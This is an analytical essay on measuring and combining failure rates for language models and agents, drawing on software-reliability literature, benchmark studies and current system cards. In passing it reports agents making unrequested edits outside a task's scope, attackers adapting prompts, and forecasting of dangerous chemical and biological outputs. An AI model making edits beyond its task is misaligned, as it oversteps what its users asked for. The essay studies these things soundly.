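In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate the reliability that aircraft software requires. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. One copy on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

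Even this understates the problem, because one failure is weak evidence about a rate. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing 10,000 copies would take 342 years to distinguish this system from one ten times worse with acceptable error rates. A failure-free test at 95% confidence would take just as long, because the copies must together run for three times the mean time to failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They examined statistical testing, trends in reliability as developers fix faults, redundancy, and good engineering practice, and found that each had limits. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these could still fall several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. Later writers often credited them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand.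 Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected this reading because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

Butler and Finelli's own figures show how much it can vary. The expected time to the first failure in testing is

(time per test) × (inputs per mission) / (failure probability per mission)

They calculated this for the same target of one in a billion, with each test taking a tenth of a second.

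| How often the system receives an input | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a second | 114,000 years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

A flight controller that receives ten inputs a second has to process 360,000 of them correctly on every mission, so the permitted failure probability per input is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. For a system that receives one input a month, the limit is 7 × 10⁻⁸, and a computer can run the necessary tests in about two weeks. Butler and Finelli considered the figures for slower systems optimistic, since these systems usually take longer to process each input. They also warned that a tester has to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than producing it.

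### From generating answers to judging them

A language model is much closer to the bottom of that table than to the top, because it handles separate requests and a provider can run many copies at once. Suppose the provider can run 1,000 requests in parallel, each taking ten seconds, and a person needs five minutes to judge an answer. The table below shows the work needed to support a claim at 95% confidence if no answer fails.

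| Failure probability claimed | Answers needed | Time to generate them | Time for people to judge them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 | 10 seconds | 25 hours |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 30 seconds | 250 hours |
| Below one in a million | 3 million | 8 hours | 140 working years |
| Below one in a billion | 3 billion | 11 months | 140,000 working years |

Generating enough answers to support a claim of one in a million takes one working day, but judging them would take longer than Butler and Finelli's 10,000 copies needed to produce one failure. A model judge could read them all, but the failures it missed would then limit the claim. Computers were also fast enough by 2011 to test conventional software very extensively in simulation, and Littlewood and Strigini expected doubts about the test equipment and the judging procedure to become more important than the number of tests. Ladkin adds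 that testers must find failures that other failures conceal.

Even where a program can check the answers, the test demands must still represent real use. If one future demand in a thousand is of a kind that the test left out, the bound on the failure probability can't go below 0.1%, however many other demands succeed. Real demands are also slow to collect. A service with 100,000 conversations a month would need two and a half years to gather 3 million, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model several times by then. A tester could instead generate 3,000 variations of each of 1,000 real requests, but in the worst case, where all the variations of a request succeed or fail together, the test provides only as much evidence as 1,000 independent trials.

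Exhaustive testing avoids the sampling problem when the set of possible inputs is small. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) uses it to find the largest problem size up to which a model makes no errors, since random sampling can miss isolated gaps in the model's ability. For multiplication, the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct made no errors with numbers up to 42, but a different prompt can produce an error within that range. The method has no obvious equivalent for open-ended conversation.

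### Adding what an assessor already believes

Other evidence about a system can reduce the amount of testing needed. During the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor, the software that shuts the reactor down was originally supposed to have a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴ per demand. Bishop and colleagues recount that the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system. Regulators accepted the lower claim based on the design process and analysis of the code, and later statistical tests supported it.

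Some people at the time reasoned that if they were fairly confident of a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, they could treat 10⁻³ as certain. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this reasoning is valid. They assumed the assessor can state only one belief, such as 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.05%, and calculated the highest expected failure probability consistent with that belief. Before any tests, it is about 1.05%, because the remaining 1% could be the probability that the system always fails. After 50 tests without a failure, it drops to 0.057%.

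On their own, 50 clean tests support an upper bound of only about 6%, so nearly all the assurance comes from the assessor's initial belief. Like the argument about replacing an old version, this method can't produce a figure below the one the assessor started with, here 0.05%. The exception is when the assessor gives some weight to the possibility that the system has no faults. If that weight is 90%, the worst-case figure after 1,000 clean tests is 0.003%, and it keeps falling with more clean tests.

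Bishop and colleagues think an expert might reasonably hold such a belief about a very simple program with some formal proof behind it. Nobody could reasonably hold it about a general-purpose language model, but it might be reasonable for a narrow safeguard around the model, such as a filter that blocks any reply containing an account number.

A worst-case figure for the next demand does not directly give one for the next thousand, and Bishop and colleagues left that problem open. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities of future operation without failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes using such results for self-driving cars, where the operator starts with a limited deployment and expands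 it as safe operation accumulates. A company could introduce a language model in the same way, provided it kept the version fixed.

### Testing where failures are common

If failures are concentrated in a few kinds of input, a tester can sample those more often and correct for it afterwards. The technique is called importance sampling. Each failure counts as

(frequency of the input in real use) / (frequency of the input in the test)

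Suppose 1% of a support service's demands concern refunds in a foreign currency, and the model fails on 5% of those and on nothing else. The overall failure probability is 0.05%, so a random test of 10,000 demands would produce about five failures. If the tester instead draws half of the 10,000 demands from foreign-currency refunds, about 250 will fail. Each counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, of a failure, so the weighted total is again about five in 10,000. But the estimate is now based on about 250 observed failures, and a random test would have to be 50 times larger to match its precision.

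In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) automated the search for inputs likely to make a model fail. They turned school mathematics problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, giving about 100,000 versions of each. Their program began by sampling all versions equally, recorded which values appeared in the failures, sampled those values more often, and repeated this ten times. They tested three small models and took the majority vote of several runs as each answer.

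Failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of failures by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In another problem, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved the number 35, because the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. On that problem, the method matched the precision of uniform sampling with 1/156 as many queries.

The 156-fold saving is exceptional. With the same mixing setting, the median of the 52 reported savings is just under threefold, and the second highest is seventeenfold. It also depended on taking a majority vote of 16 runs, which removes random errors but leaves systematic ones. With a vote of four, the saving on the same problem was only 6%. The reported counts treat each vote as one query, however many runs it takes. The saving would probably be much smaller for a service that gives each user a single answer.

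The method can distinguish models that look equally good on a benchmark. On one template, with votes of 16, the estimated failure rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For combinations of model and template with no failures in a million samples, Kim and colleagues give an upper limit of 5.3 per million, from a 99% two-sided interval. This limit applies only to one type of arithmetic problem with uniformly chosen numbers. The samples reused stored answers, so they were not a million independent trials.

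Importance sampling measures a known weakness much more efficiently than it rules out unknown ones. In the refund example, all 5,000 tests outside foreign refunds succeeded, which shows only that the failure rate there is below 0.06%. That bound is higher than the estimated failure rate of the whole service. Kim and colleagues include some ordinary sampling to guard against missing unknown weaknesses, and they acknowledge that the method depends on failures being concentrated.

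*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same principle to the outputs for a single query. Its method samples from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweights the results, and can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

### Extrapolating beyond the test

Butler and Finelli were sceptical of extrapolation. They fitted a trend to one program's failure rate as its programmers removed six bugs, then extended it to the reliability of an aircraft system. If the trend held, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that reliability, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing. No experiment could confirm that the trend continued that far.

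Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate a different quantity over a shorter distance. For each query in a test, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows an unwanted behaviour, even if that probability is only one in a million. A test of 1,000 queries therefore yields 1,000 probabilities, even if the model never fails during the test. They then use the ten highest to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

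The prediction assumes that the exponent shrinks by the same fraction with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the worst query in 10,000 would have a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about one in 32,000, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 2,400.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using models from 2024. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method was too low 72% of the time. A tenfold error is large for a datasheet, but acceptable for deciding whether a rare behaviour needs attention before release.

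For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a particular harmful text directly from the model's token probabilities. A buyer may not have access to those probabilities, and a low probability for one text does not rule out other harmful answers. The method also assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Within those conditions, it can provide a forecast with a record of past errors, which Butler and Finelli's trend line could not. That record covers only the roughly thousandfold range that Jones and colleagues tested.

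### An acceptance decision

Zhao also gives a hypothetical test result for the billing-support service, where the 95% upper bound on the probability of a severe failure must be below 2.5%. The estimate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%. The estimate is below the limit but the bound is not, so the evidence does not support acceptance, although the true failure probability may still be below 2.5%.

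Zhao gives no sample size, but 12 failures in 667 independent conversations would produce these figures. At the 60% confidence that chip makers typically use, the same results would give a bound of 2.0%, and the service would pass.

The supplier can run a larger test. With 26 failures in 1,450 conversations, the estimate would still be 1.8% and the bound would fall just below 2.5%. But if the true rate is 1.8%, there will be more than 26 failures nearly half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the supplier should plan about 2,800 conversations and fix the number in advance. If several conversations come from the same customer or concern the same billing error, the supplier will need even more conversations.

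### Which entries are estimates and which are bounds

The same kind of entry can change category as evidence accumulates, so the table gives the usual category for a service with a few thousand judged conversations.

| Datasheet entry | What testing can support |
|---|---|
| Failure rate on common tasks | An estimate with an interval, after ten or more failures |
| Disagreement between repeated runs | An estimate with an interval |
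| Failure rate in a domain with few tests | A wide interval, or only an upper bound |
| Rare, severe failures | An upper bound |
| Rare failures in a known weak spot | An estimate from weighted sampling, with a separate bound for everything else |
| Rare behaviour in a much larger deployment | A forecast, with the method's past errors |
| Failures that the judge can't recognise | No figure |
| Kinds of use absent from the test | No figure |
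| Behaviour under attack | No general figure |

A company that tested only English conversations has no reliability figure for Polish ones. It can either test some Polish conversations or exclude them from its claim.

Attackers choose their inputs and, as Zhao points out, can adapt them to the service's defences, so the operational profile doesn't describe their behaviour. If a prompt succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. A tester can state how often a fixed collection of attacks succeeded, with an exact interval, but that interval doesn't cover attacks devised later.

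## Combining a model's figures into a figure for a system

Engineers use component failure rates mainly to calculate how often a whole system will fail. A language model is usually part of a system too. An agent may call it a hundred times in one task, another model may check its answers, and staff may take over the cases it declines. A designer would like to combine the model's figures the way engineers combine figures for chips.

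### The rules for components

If a system needs all of its parts, their failure rates add. Three chips with rates of 12, 18 and 30 FIT make a circuit with a rate of 60 FIT. For parts that work on demand, the success probabilities multiply:

P(system works) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If one part is a backup for another, the system fails only when both do, so the failure probabilities multiply. Two parts that each fail on 5% of demands fail together on 0.25% of demands (0.05 × 0.05).

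Both products assume that the parts fail independently. But a power surge that destroys a part may also destroy its backup, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The simplest correction assumes that a share β of each part's failures always hits both parts:

P(both fail) = β × p + [(1 − β) × p]²

With p at 5% and β at 10%, this gives 0.5% + 0.2%, or 0.7%, nearly three times the figure for independent parts. The common cause matters even more when the parts are more reliable. If each part fails once in 1,000 demands, independent parts fail together once in a million, but a 10% common-cause share raises the rate to about one in 10,000.

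PRISM, one of the prediction methods that Peter and colleagues review, also adds terms for failures that don't come from parts, such as interface, software and mechanical problems.

### A long task as a chain of steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error (0.99¹⁰⁰). To do so 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

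Agents can do better than this because they sometimes notice and correct their mistakes. If an agent corrects 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and it completes 82% of tasks. The steps may also depend on one another, so a per-step error rate of 1% is compatible with almost any task success rate. The agent completes 99% of tasks if all the errors fall in the same 1% of them, and none if every task contains exactly one uncorrected error.

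METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures success on whole tasks instead. It times skilled people on software tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agents' success rate against the human time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve reaches 50%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. This is the constant-rate model used for chips, with human minutes in place of operating hours. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude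 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes.

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^k]

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k significantly below 1, typically about 0.6, and k for people was about 0.37. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task.

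Ruiqi Zhao (not the Zhao of earlier sections) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that the curve can't support this conclusion. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks of each length and eight hours on the others. The agent completes 73% of 30-minute tasks. If the same constant rate applied to every task, it would complete 8% of four-hour tasks, but it completes 36%, nearly all from the easier half. The failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each one. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

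If the failure rate is constant, four runs of a task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally demanding task four times as long. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row should therefore be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. Ruiqi Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which this length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. This suggests that risk grows faster than task length, which is the opposite of Ord's second conclusion. Errors may build up during a task, or longer tasks may be harder from the start. It is usually impossible to tell these explanations apart from results recorded only at the end of a task.

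### The same steps in a longer task

Ruiqi Zhao tested this directly with chains of simple arithmetic. At each step, the model multiplied the previous result by a number from one list and added a number from another. Each 48-step chain began with the same 24 steps as a 24-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

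The model did even worse on the second half of the long chain. It got all 48 steps right about 50 percentage points less often than its success rate on the first 24 steps of the same runs would predict.

In a later experiment, most of the drop on the first 24 steps came from the longer lists of numbers, although these added only 144 tokens to the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also did 31.5 points worse on the same steps in a longer task, and the longer lists caused about half of that drop. When Qwen3-8B received the correct result of step 24 and did steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to the level for short tasks. A system that restarts from verified intermediate results could therefore make the chain calculation more realistic, but it would need a reliable way to verify them. The experiments covered two fairly small models on one artificial task without tools, so the effect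 may be much larger or smaller for current agents.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 more realistic tasks. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on tasks of two hours or more. They say that reliability falls faster than a chain of independent steps would predict, but their calculation treats tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as only four times as long as the shortest ones. With the stated lengths, reliability falls more slowly than such a chain would predict. DeepSeek V3, for example, completed 93% of the shortest tasks and 80% of the longest. The longest tasks are at least 24 times as long, so a constant failure rate would give a success rate of at most 17% on them.

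The results also show that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may require four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of similar length require 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest tasks, scores on a scale that gives partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

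One model, GLM-4.5 Air, stopped before finishing the first subtask in 1% of attempts at the shortest tasks and 25% at the longest. Khanal and colleagues attribute this increase to agents persisting in early errors, but it is at least as consistent with long tasks being harder from the start.

### Horizons at higher success rates

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) puts the 50% horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Few buyers would accept a component that fails half the time, so the table shows what a 27-hour horizon would imply at higher success rates under three curves. The log-logistic curve is the kind METR fits, here with the 80% horizon set at a quarter of the 50% horizon.

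| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 6.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 16 minutes |

The curves agree within about a factor of two at 80% but differ by a factor of 17 at 99%. Ord reports that the Weibull curve fitted to METR's earlier data gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve did, and that the data can't show which is right. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

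The 50% horizons are uncertain too, because they depend on how long people take to do the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Horizons are therefore better for tracking progress than for calculating reliability, and a buyer who needs 99% success on one-hour tasks has to test the model on tasks of that length.

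### Backups that fail together

Identical copies of a program are poor backups for one another because they contain the same faults. Engineers have therefore tried giving one specification to several teams and having each write its own program. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson that did this. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because separate teams had introduced faults that showed up on the same inputs. The teams also worked from the same specification, so any mistake in it would have reached every program.

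Separate versions can still help. According to Daniels and Tudor, Hatton estimated in 1997 from the same experimental data that a majority vote of three versions would fail five to nine times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, each once in 1,000 demands, the vote would have failed more than 300 times less often.

Testing can't easily establish independence. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli consider three programs that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, a majority vote among them has about a 10⁻⁸ chance of failing per hour. If they don't, the chance could be as high as about 0.5% per hour, since every failure might involve two programs at once. To rule this out, a tester must show that pairs of programs fail together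 less often than the system's target allows, which takes as impractically long as testing the whole system.

*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) gives a method that does not assume independence. Suppose three programs each pass n separate tests without a failure, and the system takes a majority vote. In the worst case, two of the programs share a fault that would defeat the vote. Any of the 2n tests of those two programs could have revealed the fault, so the 95% upper bound on the system's failure probability is 3.0/(2n). With 3,000 tests of each program, this bound is 0.05%, half the 0.1% bound for a single program. Assuming independence and a failure probability of 0.1% for each program would give 0.0003% for the system.

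For a chain of ten parts that each pass 3,000 tests, the same method gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the probability of failure, while adding up the parts' bounds gives 1%. If the parts' failure probabilities did add up to 1%, at least one of the 30,000 tests would almost certainly have failed. Adding the upper bounds from ten chip datasheets overstates the risk for the same reason. However, the method requires tests without failures, so for a language model it suits only rare and severe failures.

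### Votes among language models

Repeated runs of one language model are far from independent. METR normally runs each task six times. GPT-5, a 2025 model, was tested on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, which is close to its time horizon. It succeeded in every run on about a third of these tasks, failed in every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would fail on fewer than 2% of tasks.

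The benefit of voting depends on how failures are spread over requests. The invented datasheet entry for stability had a 4% failure probability, and two runs of the same wording ended differently 3% of the time. A model would have these figures if it always failed on 2.5% of requests and failed about 1.6% of the time on each of the others. A majority vote of three runs would then reduce the failure probability to about 2.5%. But a model that always fails on 1% of requests and fails half the time on another 6% would have the same two figures, and voting would leave its failure probability at 4%.

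Different models also share many errors. In *Taxi*, the study of security warnings described earlier, four models were all wrong on the same 21% of warnings, compared with about 4% if their errors had been independent. If the four had equal error rates, the common-cause formula extended to four models gives a β of about 45%. The table applies this β to models that each fail on 5% of demands, assuming that a common cause affects all of them.

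| Arrangement | Independent | β = 10% | β = 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, both wrong | 0.25% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Three models, majority wrong | 0.7% | 1.1% | 2.5% |

With a β of 45%, a majority vote of three models only halves the failure probability. β may be lower on easier tasks. Each security warning also had only two possible verdicts, so any two models that were wrong agreed. On open questions, wrong answers may differ, and a system can treat the lack of a majority as a sign of possible error.

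The two-model row is also optimistic for a working system. A backup chip takes over when the main chip visibly fails, but a model's wrong answer often looks like a right one. When two models disagree, the system needs another way to determine which is right.

### Detecting errors

Safety engineers use the term diagnostic coverage for the share of dangerous failures that a system's own checks detect. If a model fails on 5% of demands and a check catches 80% of the failures, the undetected share is

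0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 1%

The system must still retry the other 4%, pass them to staff or refuse them. The check will also flag some correct answers. If it flags 10% of them, staff must review 13.5% of all demands to catch the 4% that are failures.

A system could use the model's stated confidence as a check, flagging every answer below some threshold. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, which good calibration alone does not guarantee. A model that always claims 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. The useful measure is discrimination, the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. The table shows how many correct answers a system would also flag when catching 80% of the errors, if the confidence scores for correct and wrong answers follow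 bell curves of equal width.

| Discrimination | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (no better than chance) | 80% |
| 0.8 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 7% |

Most agents in the Princeton study were close to the top row on the customer-service tasks, so a threshold that flagged a fifth of their answers would catch only about a fifth of their errors.

A designer could instead use a second model as the check, with both models answering the same yes/no questions and the system flagging every disagreement. The check then catches only the errors the two models don't share. If both models have a 5% error rate and β is 45%, the check catches just over half of the first model's errors, and 2.3% of demands end in an undetected error.

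If a model fails on 5% of demands, two checks that each catch 80% of failures would leave 0.2% of demands with an undetected failure, provided the checks miss failures independently. But the failures that get past one check may be the hardest to spot. In the worst case, the other check catches none of them, and 1% of demands have an undetected failure.

Coverage is also specific to a version of the model. Suppose an update reduces the error rate from 5% to 2% by removing mostly obvious errors, and the check now catches only half of those that remain. Users still receive an undetected error on 1% of demands.

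### Entries a designer would need

Each of these calculations requires more than a failure probability for single demands. The table lists the additional entries and the tests that could supply them.

| Entry | Test | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors in common with a named other model | Both models answer the same demands | Backups and votes between models |
| Spread of failure probabilities across tasks | Many runs of each task | Retries and votes among runs |
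| Coverage and false-alarm rate of a named check | The check judges known failures and known good outputs | Undetected errors and review work |
| Success on the same early steps in short and long tasks | Score each run at fixed checkpoints | Chains of steps |
| Share of mistakes that the agent repairs | Insert known errors partway through tasks | Chains of steps |

The checkpoint entry should take little extra work. Ruiqi Zhao points out that if a benchmark already repeats runs, it only has to record whether each run is still correct at a point fixed in advance, provided short and long tasks begin with comparable steps.

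Error correlation is harder to put on a datasheet because it is a property of a pair of models, and ten models make 45 pairs. Suppliers could instead publish each model's result on every question of a shared test, so that buyers could count the errors any two models have in common. A buyer who has a complete system can do without most of these datasheet entries by testing the system as a whole, because the result includes the effect of any correlations between its parts.

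## What model cards, system cards and evaluation reports state today

Anyone who wants these entries for a real model has to look in its model card or system card, which the developer publishes when it releases the model. Some are now hundreds of pages long and include repeated runs, confidence intervals and comparisons with earlier versions. But few of the results could go straight into a datasheet, mainly because each test has its own definition of failure and its own configuration.

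### Origins in the component datasheet

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues pointed out that every electronic component comes with a datasheet of its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They proposed an equivalent for the datasets that developers use to train models. Their datasheet is a list of questions about why someone collected the data, what it contains and how others may use it. One question covers errors and noise in the data. The datasheet doesn't include a failure rate, because a dataset doesn't perform a task.

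*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) recommends that developers break results down by group, such as age or skin type, and by conditions such as lighting. It also recommends that they explain how they estimated uncertainty, for instance by averaging several runs, and give confidence intervals where possible. Its worked example gives false-positive and false-negative rates for each age group and gender for a program that detects smiles in photographs. A buyer who knew the mix of faces in their own photographs could weight those rates to get a failure probability.

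IBM researchers proposed a third type of document in *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019). They modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that a product meets a standard. A FactSheet describes a whole service rather than a model, and includes questions about test methods, results and drift.

All three proposals came before general-purpose chatbots. One table can cover a smile detector, which has one task and can make two kinds of error. Because a language model has no fixed task, developers report dozens of separate tests.

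### A current card, entry by entry

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September, has more than 200 pages. The two products use the same weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is on general sale. The table compares the card with the datasheet entries from earlier sections.

| Datasheet entry | What the card contains |
|---|---|
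| Definition of failure | A separate one for each test |
| Error rates by domain | Scores by benchmark, including health, law, coding and several languages |
| Number of runs | Usually five per task, and up to 16 |
| Confidence intervals | "Shown with 95% CI" on many charts of behaviour, but none in the main table of capabilities |
| Repeated or reworded demands | A score out of 10 for behaving alike on "the same or similar scenarios" |
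| Tested configuration | "adaptive thinking at max effort, default sampling settings", with exceptions by test |
| Previous version | Fable 5 beside Fable 5.1 |
| Validity period | A publication date, and no section on expiry |

This is much more than a list of scores. It includes, for example, the number of runs and the reasoning setting, both of which a buyer needs to repeat a test. The weakest entries are the last one and the one for repeated demands. A score out of 10 for consistent behaviour can show that one model is steadier than another, but it can't be converted into the share of repeated requests that end differently.

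A comparison with an earlier model also doesn't show a buyer how often either model fails, only which of the two did better. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), "safer than its predecessor" means that a model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. OpenAI summarises the safety of GPT-6 Astra as a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra handled unsafe requests better without refusing more harmless ones.

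### Two error bars that mean different things

The Fable 5.1 card includes error bars for two similar tests, but the two sets of error bars don't seem to measure the same thing. One of the tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, has 66 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic ran each task 15 times with Fable 5.1, which succeeded in 55.8% of 990 trials, and 10 times with Mythos 5.1, which succeeded in 60.9% of 660 trials. The card reports a standard error of 1.6 to 2 percentage points for every model.

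The usual formula for independent trials gives an error of 1.6 points for Fable 5.1 and 1.9 points for Mythos 5.1. These figures closely match the published range, so Anthropic probably treated all the trials as independent. An error this small would apply to new tasks only if all 66 tasks were equally hard.

Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks from scientific research, and Fable 5.1 succeeded in 52.6% of 700 trials. The same formula would give a standard error of 1.9 points, but here Anthropic states 3.5 to 4.5. Anthropic explains that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, because any given model solves two-thirds of them either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. If the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 vary as much as these, its standard error for new tasks would be about 3.6 to 4.6 points, more than twice the published figure.

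NIST AI 800-3, a report on statistical models for evaluation, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents. A buyer nearly always wants the second, but the first is enough for comparing two models on the same tasks. Even then, Fable 5.1's 3.5-point lead over Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

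NIST released a draft of a companion document, AI 800-2, in January 2026. It covers automated benchmark tests of language models, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. Both documents are voluntary.

### Failure rates that depend on the threshold

The card contains one figure that Anthropic calls a failure rate. It comes from FrontierSWE v2, a set of 34 engineering projects on which the strongest models often work for nearly 20 hours. Proximal, the company that built the test, ran each project five times and graded every trial from 0 to 1. Fable 5.1 had an "outright failure rate" of 5%, compared with 6% for Opus 5 and 8% for Fable 5.

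With about 170 trials per model, 5% is roughly nine failures and 8% roughly fourteen. Even if the trials were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 3% to 10% and 5% to 13%, so the test can't establish that the newer model fails outright less often.

The threshold affects the failure rate even more. Anthropic also reports that 38% of Fable 5.1's trials scored above 0.8, so a buyer who can only use work of that quality would put the failure rate at 62%, from the same trials that produced the 5%.

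FrontierCode, a test of changes to existing software, has a stricter rule that counts any edit outside the scope of the task as a failure, even when the edit is correct or helpful. At higher reasoning settings, Fable 5.1 solved more tasks but also made more unrequested edits, such as adding a comment in a neighbouring file. Its overall score therefore peaked at medium effort, at 63.6% on the larger task set, slightly below Fable 5's best score of 64.9%. A maintainer who reviews every changed line might also count such edits as failures, but someone who only wants the bug fixed would probably prefer the higher setting.

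Anthropic reports faults in the tests themselves. On DeepSWE, another coding test, hidden checks written for one reference solution failed some programs that were as good or more thorough. In CritPt, a set of 71 physics problems, experts found 31 problem statements ambiguous, incomplete or misprinted, and Anthropic reports results on a corrected version. It also left out 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, where a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the original programs scored below 0.9 on their own tests. These changes make the scores more accurate, but a score from Anthropic and one from another laboratory may come from different tests with the same name.

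The choice of judge can have a similar effect. For DRACO, a test of research reports, Anthropic had to replace the original judge model because it is no longer available. The DRACO paper reports that changing the judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking of systems. Such scores can be used to rank systems but not as failure rates, because the uncertainty from the judge alone exceeds most differences between current models.

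A component specification also states the limit that separates a pass from a fail, but some language model tests have no published limit. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's tests of whether its next model could help develop new biological weapons. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what result would have crossed it. With only 16 participants, the exact 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 54% to 96%, so a numerical limit would have been hard to apply.

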